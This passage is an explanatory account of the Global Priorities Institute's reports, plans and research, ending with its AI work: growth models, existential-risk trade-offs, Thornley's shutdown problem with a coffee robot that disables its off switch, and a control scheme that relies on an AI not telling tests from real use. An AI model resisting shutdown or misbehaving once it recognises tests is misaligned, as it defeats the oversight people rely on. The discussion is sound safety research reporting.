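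The result is relevant to laws that force charitable funds to pay out. In June 2021 two US senators proposed a bill that would effectively speed up giving from donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. Trammell's model gives a patient donor a reason to wait, though critics see slow payouts as hoarding or tax avoidance.

The model leaves out much of what could go wrong over several centuries, such as confiscation or trustees who stop caring about the original purpose. Bouchard (2025) raises a simpler difficulty in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. A donor could give cash now to poor people, who could invest it in the same index fund themselves. If they would rather spend it, the donor needs a reason to overrule them. One possible reason is that she cares equally about people not yet born, who cannot choose for themselves.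 The strength of that reason depends on the case for not discounting their well-being.

### GPI's criticisms of itself

GPI acknowledged a "heavy preponderance of white males" at the institute, as in philosophy, economics and effective altruism generally, and feared that this would put other people off the field. It set targets for women's participation in workshops and visits somewhat above their share of the relevant disciplines, and met most of them, but gave no figures. GPI's October 2020 job advertisement, *Senior Research Fellows in Philosophy*, had already encouraged women and black and ethnic minority candidates to apply because GPI employed too few of them.

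GPI also had no agreed way to measure its progress. It counted papers without regard to their quality, their importance to its mission or their effect on philanthropy. A project to find better measures began in 2021 and stopped when the research manager resigned.

GPI's third worry was that its research could become too "ivory-tower", serving academic philosophers and economists while neglecting people who decide where money goes. GPI had just moved into Trajan House in Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and other related organisations, so some of those people now worked in the same building.

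A reader on the EA Forum asked what GPI wanted people to do with its papers, much as Sempere had a few months earlier. This time a GPI researcher answered, presumably Trammell, since the reply describes his work as the writer's own. His main goal was to produce research that philanthropists find useful, and his second was to persuade other academics to take up similar questions. He was not trying to change policy, but he said colleagues might have different goals.

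Trammell's best example was the Patient Philanthropy Fund, whose managers may wait centuries before making large grants, according to Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Founders Pledge (2020) says that recent research, most notably his early work, prompted the idea "in large part". It wrote this in January 2020, more than a year before the working paper, so the idea spread well before GPI published the full model.

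He also noted that professors at Yale and the University of Michigan were teaching courses on longtermism that drew largely on GPI papers. But he warned against judging philosophy by quick results. Most philosophers have almost no impact, he wrote, while a few, such as Locke and Marx, have had an enormous and mostly indirect one. That may be true, but it makes the missing measures of progress harder to supply, because a paper that nobody has used yet could eventually have an enormous impact or almost none.

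### What came of the plans for 2022

GPI's most ambitious plan was for long-term forecasting, which it thought could become one of its main research areas, especially in economics. GPI hoped to answer the objection that people know too little about the far future to improve it. The plan included a network of researchers and a list of forecasting questions important to longtermism.

GPI held a workshop on forecasting existential risks in June 2022. Prieto (2022) presented Open Philanthropy's methods there, with a sample table that included a 40% forecast that GPI would run such a workshop, which Prieto had marked true. But forecasting never became a main research area. The closing list has no section for it, only scattered papers such as a 2023 study of how to estimate long-term effects without long-term data. Even a successful programme could not have met Thorstad's complaint quickly, because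 it would take a century to build a track record for 100-year forecasts.

The plan to work with other disciplines succeeded in psychology. Eva Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* named it as a field GPI was trying to enter. GPI's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) begins with people's values and how to foster values that would improve the future. By the time GPI closed, it described itself as an institute of philosophy, economics and psychology, and its list of papers included about 20 in psychology. Law and history, the other two disciplines GPI had named, have neither a research agenda nor a section of the list.

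GPI set itself "ambitious targets" for papers in 2022 but did not publish the numbers, so outsiders cannot check whether it met them. The eight papers in the 2020–21 appendix give some idea of its pace. Three have appeared in journals, John and MacAskill's appeared in a book, and Thorstad's is forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. The other three, including Trammell's, were still working papers when GPI closed.

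GPI delivered the short, accessible summaries of its most important papers that it had promised for effective altruists. Riley Harris, for instance, wrote the summary of Thorstad's argument. GPI also kept up its contact with outside academics. Fikri Pitsuwan won its prize for the best paper from the 2021 summer programme, and the paper joined GPI's working paper series in 2022. Karri Heikkinen was among the winners of GPI's *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* (2022), for the paper criticising Greaves and MacAskill.

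The longest project was a book on longtermism. By the time of the report, GPI had commitments for 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors, and Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal. *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Thorstad, Barrett and Greaves, came out in 2025, the year GPI closed. It includes Greaves and MacAskill's paper as well as more sceptical chapters, including one in which the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective.

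## Artificial intelligence in the reports and in the institute's later work

The Global Priorities Institute does not mention artificial intelligence in its 2018–19 or 2020–21 report. In the 2018–19 report, it refers to "risks of premature human extinction" without naming any. None of the plans for 2022 in the 2020–21 report concerns AI. Sempere quotes only the institute's aims from the 2019–20 report, and AI does not appear there either.

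The item closest to AI in the 2020–21 report is *Simulation expectation*, a paper in the appendix in which Teruji Thomas argues that he is much more likely to be living in a computer simulation than at the ground level of reality. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) later listed the paper under "Digital Minds". The report leaves out *Truthful AI*, a long paper from October 2021 about holding AI systems to a standard of not stating falsehoods. Most of the work on that paper came from the Future of Humanity Institute, but Adam Bales, who joined GPI that month, was a co-author.

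The research agenda comes slightly closer to the subject. In the October 2020 version, Greaves and colleagues name AI in only one question in the chapter on longtermism, where they ask economists whether rapid improvements in AI would bring much faster growth. They name climate change in their questions about catastrophic risk and use engineered pandemics as an example in another question. The dangers of AI come up only in the reading lists, which include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky asking whether slower growth would improve the chances of a friendly AI.

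GPI's researchers thought AI mattered. Greaves and MacAskill had used spending on AI safety as one of their main examples in arguing for strong longtermism. But the Future of Humanity Institute already had an AI safety group and, until 2021, a centre for AI governance, so GPI had some reason to work on other things.

### Growth when machines can replace workers

Two papers in GPI's series bear on AI, and both are about growth. Philip Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek wrote *Economic growth under transformative AI*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a student at Columbia University, wrote *Existential risk and growth*. The agenda links to both papers, so they were on GPI's website by October 2020. They appeared too late for the first report, and the appendix to the third lists neither, so only the second report could have mentioned them.

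Trammell and Korinek survey economists' models of AI and put them in a common framework. The main idea needs only a simple production function,

$$Y=A\sqrt{KL},$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. In an invented example, $A$ is 0.6, there is one unit of labour, people save 30% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital grows to about 13 units and then stops, because by then all the saving goes on replacing what wears out. Output stops at 2.16. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are no more workers to use it.

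Now suppose that one unit of capital can buy a robot that does everything a unit of labour does. The owners turn a little under half their capital into robots, and the production function becomes

$$Y=\frac{A}{2}(K+L).$$

Output jumps to about 4.2. Doubling the capital now nearly doubles output, so growth no longer stops but settles at 4% a year, even if technology never improves again. If $A$ also rises by 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years, and by then capital is growing at 13% a year.

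The wage, which is what one more unit of labour adds to output, at first falls from 1.08 to 0.30 because an employer can always buy a robot instead. Labour's share of income drops from a half to about 7% and keeps falling. Better technology later raises wages again, but most of the income goes to the owners of capital.

AI might also do research. Machines would then improve the technology that makes more machines, and growth could speed up much more sharply. If the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after 40 years. That can't literally happen, but it shows how different the result is from steady 4% growth.

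The survey leaves open which of these models is right. Much depends on whether there will still be tasks that machines can't do. If production needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, each taking a tenth of the workforce, and machines do nine of them at no cost, everyone can move to the tenth. Output then rises tenfold but no further. So AI that does 90% of all work could have a large one-off effect, while AI that does all of it could permanently change the growth rate.

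### Whether growth makes catastrophe more likely

Faster economic growth is worth little if it ends in extinction. In November 2018 the Global Priorities Institute was already asking what rate of growth is best, given the risks, and how a country should choose its rate when its growth endangers others.

Aschenbrenner studied this with a model in which the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

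$$\delta = k\,\frac{C^{\varepsilon}}{H^{\beta}}.$$

Here $C$ is consumption and $H$ is the amount of safety that society produces. The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, $\beta$ measures how well safety work lowers it, and $k$ is a constant. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption but have more to lose by dying, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety.

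With both exponents equal to 1, the risk depends only on the ratio of consumption to safety. If consumption doubles while safety rises by half, the risk goes up by a third. If consumption then doubles again while safety triples, the risk goes down by a third. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be near the peak of this rise and fall, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to prevent it. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but bring the safer period sooner, and stagnation could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of risk.

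The conclusion depends on the exponents. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, safety has to quadruple every time consumption doubles to keep the risk constant. When consumption is that dangerous and research gets harder quickly, a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable.

David Thorstad's more basic objection was that consumption does not cause most of the risks that worry longtermists. Buying more goods may worsen climate change, but new technology makes an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI possible.

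The dispute matters because of a result in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*. Suppose civilisation faces the same risk $r$ in every century and produces value $v$ in each century it survives. Surviving the present century is then worth $v/r$ in expectation. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of survival by $fr$, so it is worth

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

If later centuries are just as dangerous as this one, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century of civilisation, however high that risk is. Reducing risk now has astronomical benefits only if the risk later becomes very low. Aschenbrenner's model provides one of the few worked-out reasons to believe that it will.

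The 2024 version, by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, adds an argument that doesn't depend on people spending more on safety as they get richer. If the danger depends on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous stage lasts 100 years with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, which makes the total risk about 18%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10%.

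But speed may add danger. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk, the chance is back at 18%, and if it quadruples the yearly risk, the chance is 33%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that faster progress usually lowers the total risk unless policy fails badly or speed adds enough danger of its own. Many people fear both exceptions in the case of AI, since companies racing each other have less time to test their systems, and the harm would fall mostly on others. The argument is also about speeding up all technology together, so it doesn't support speeding up AI alone.

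Chad Jones, the Stanford economist who gave GPI's 2021 Atkinson lecture, applied the same trade-off to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one of his examples, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year. If each doubling of income is equally valuable to people, they should use the AI for about 40 years. That makes them more than 50 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the value of extra income falls off faster, they should be far more cautious. Because the result depends so heavily on one assumption about preferences, there is good reason not to base policy on any single version of the model.

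### What outsiders made of it

Readers at the time disagreed about whether GPI's other work had anything to do with AI. The EA Forum's page on GPI links to two reviews by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI alignment groups each year to help donors choose. Larks included GPI because much of its philosophy seemed relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Of the seven GPI papers in the 2020 review, only Trammell and Korinek's is about AI. The 2021 review, which was meant to cover only the more relevant papers, includes four, on strong longtermism, its scope, the Asymmetry and the simulation argument.

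Sempere, on the other hand, did not think that helping people build safer AI was GPI's focus. The two views are largely compatible. GPI's papers on how much the far future matters addressed a question that someone deciding whether to fund AI safety needs to answer, but an engineer trying to make a system safe would have found little to use in them.

### Papers on AI risk

This changed within a few years. The Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists 13 philosophy papers under "Risks From Artificial Intelligence", all dated 2023 or later. Some had appeared earlier as drafts, including Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which came out in the working paper series in 2022.

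Bales wrote or co-wrote four of the 13. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, he leaves the odds of a takeover to people who know the technology and asks what would count as one, and when AI systems gaining power would mean humans losing it. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, he shows that a popular argument fails to establish that advanced AI must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which means having a consistent ranking of all outcomes and choosing the gamble with the best average. The argument relies on the premise that advanced AI would presumably avoid the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money.

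Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing an AI system that pursues its goals well but neither resists nor seeks being switched off. Thornley proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem natural will often try to control whether the off button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

For example, a hypothetical robot will make one cup of coffee if someone switches it off at noon and ten if nobody does. If it wants to make more coffee, it has a reason to disable its off switch. Its designers could make it exactly indifferent between one cup with a shutdown and ten without. But it would still prefer 11 cups to ten, so it would also prefer 11 without a shutdown to one with it, and would disable the switch for the chance to make 11.

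Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferences only between working lives of the same length. It has no preference between a short life and a long one, even if one of them includes an extra cup. Suppose that disabling the button means making one fewer cup. The robot would then make none instead of one if its life turned out short, and nine instead of ten if it turned out long. Because this is worse at each length and the robot has no preference between lengths, it doesn't disable the button.

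An agent like this has no complete ranking of outcomes, so it is not an expected utility maximiser. If Bales's opponents were right, training for competence would tend to remove the feature that makes it safe. Thornley and several co-authors have trained simple agents to behave roughly as he proposes, choosing at random between short and long lives and doing well in whichever they choose. But these agents moved around small grids collecting coins, so their behaviour is weak evidence about systems that can make plans and understand what an off button is.

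Thorstad, again the main sceptic, disputes the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that the growth it assumes is implausibly fast, because good ideas get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. He cites, among other evidence, an economic study that found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

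His opponents can answer that AI would also do research. If each doubling of ability makes the next one twice as hard but triples the research effort, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates. If it makes the next one three times as hard and only doubles the effort, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. The chip figures measure how fast the difficulty rose while humans did the research. They don't show how fast the effort would grow once machines do it, a question Trammell and Korinek also left open.

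GPI's economists also worked on how to control AI systems. Eric Chen and Alexis Ghersengorin, with Sami Petersen, studied how to deal with a system that may have bad aims but cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that the system gains 10 by misbehaving in real use and loses 1 by misbehaving in a test. If there are more than ten tests for every real use, it can expect to lose more than it gains by misbehaving. The method fails if the system learns to recognise the tests.

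### Whether AI systems could be wronged

Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad write in *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment* that deceiving an AI system about whether its situation is real, or training it not to mind being switched off, raises moral concerns if the system is conscious. They argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to both keep those systems safe and treat them well. Bales argues in *Against willing AI servitude* that making such a system want to serve people would not solve the problem, because designing it that way violates its autonomy.

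Whether computers could be conscious is disputed. In a well-known argument, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave as before, and it seems incredible that their experience could fade or suddenly vanish without their noticing. Chalmers concludes that the person made of chips should be conscious too. Andreas Mogensen replied that the argument can fail if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole. He concluded that people should be less confident that something built very differently from a brain could be conscious. *Taking AI welfare seriously* (2024), co-written by another GPI philosopher, Patrick Butlin, argued that the chance of conscious AI in the near future is high enough for companies to start preparing.

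Lucius Caviola, a psychologist at GPI, and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and the public about whether AI systems could have experiences. Caviola also worked on how society might respond if AI systems did have experiences.

### The last two years

GPI's turn to AI began under Greaves and went furthest under Eva Vivalt. Vivalt published her plans as incoming director on 26 April 2023, according to the EA Forum. By then, Bales had been at GPI for 18 months and Thorstad's paper on the singularity was out. Most of the AI papers date from 2024 and 2025.

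GPI announced new research agendas on 29 November 2024, and it had separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology by the time it closed at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, the institute doesn't explain why it closed. It writes that the agendas still contain many areas with "substantial room for further research" and that a community of interested researchers will carry on parts of the work.

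The Future of Humanity Institute, which also belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, had closed in April 2024. It blamed growing administrative difficulties with the faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money. GPI has not said whether it had similar difficulties.
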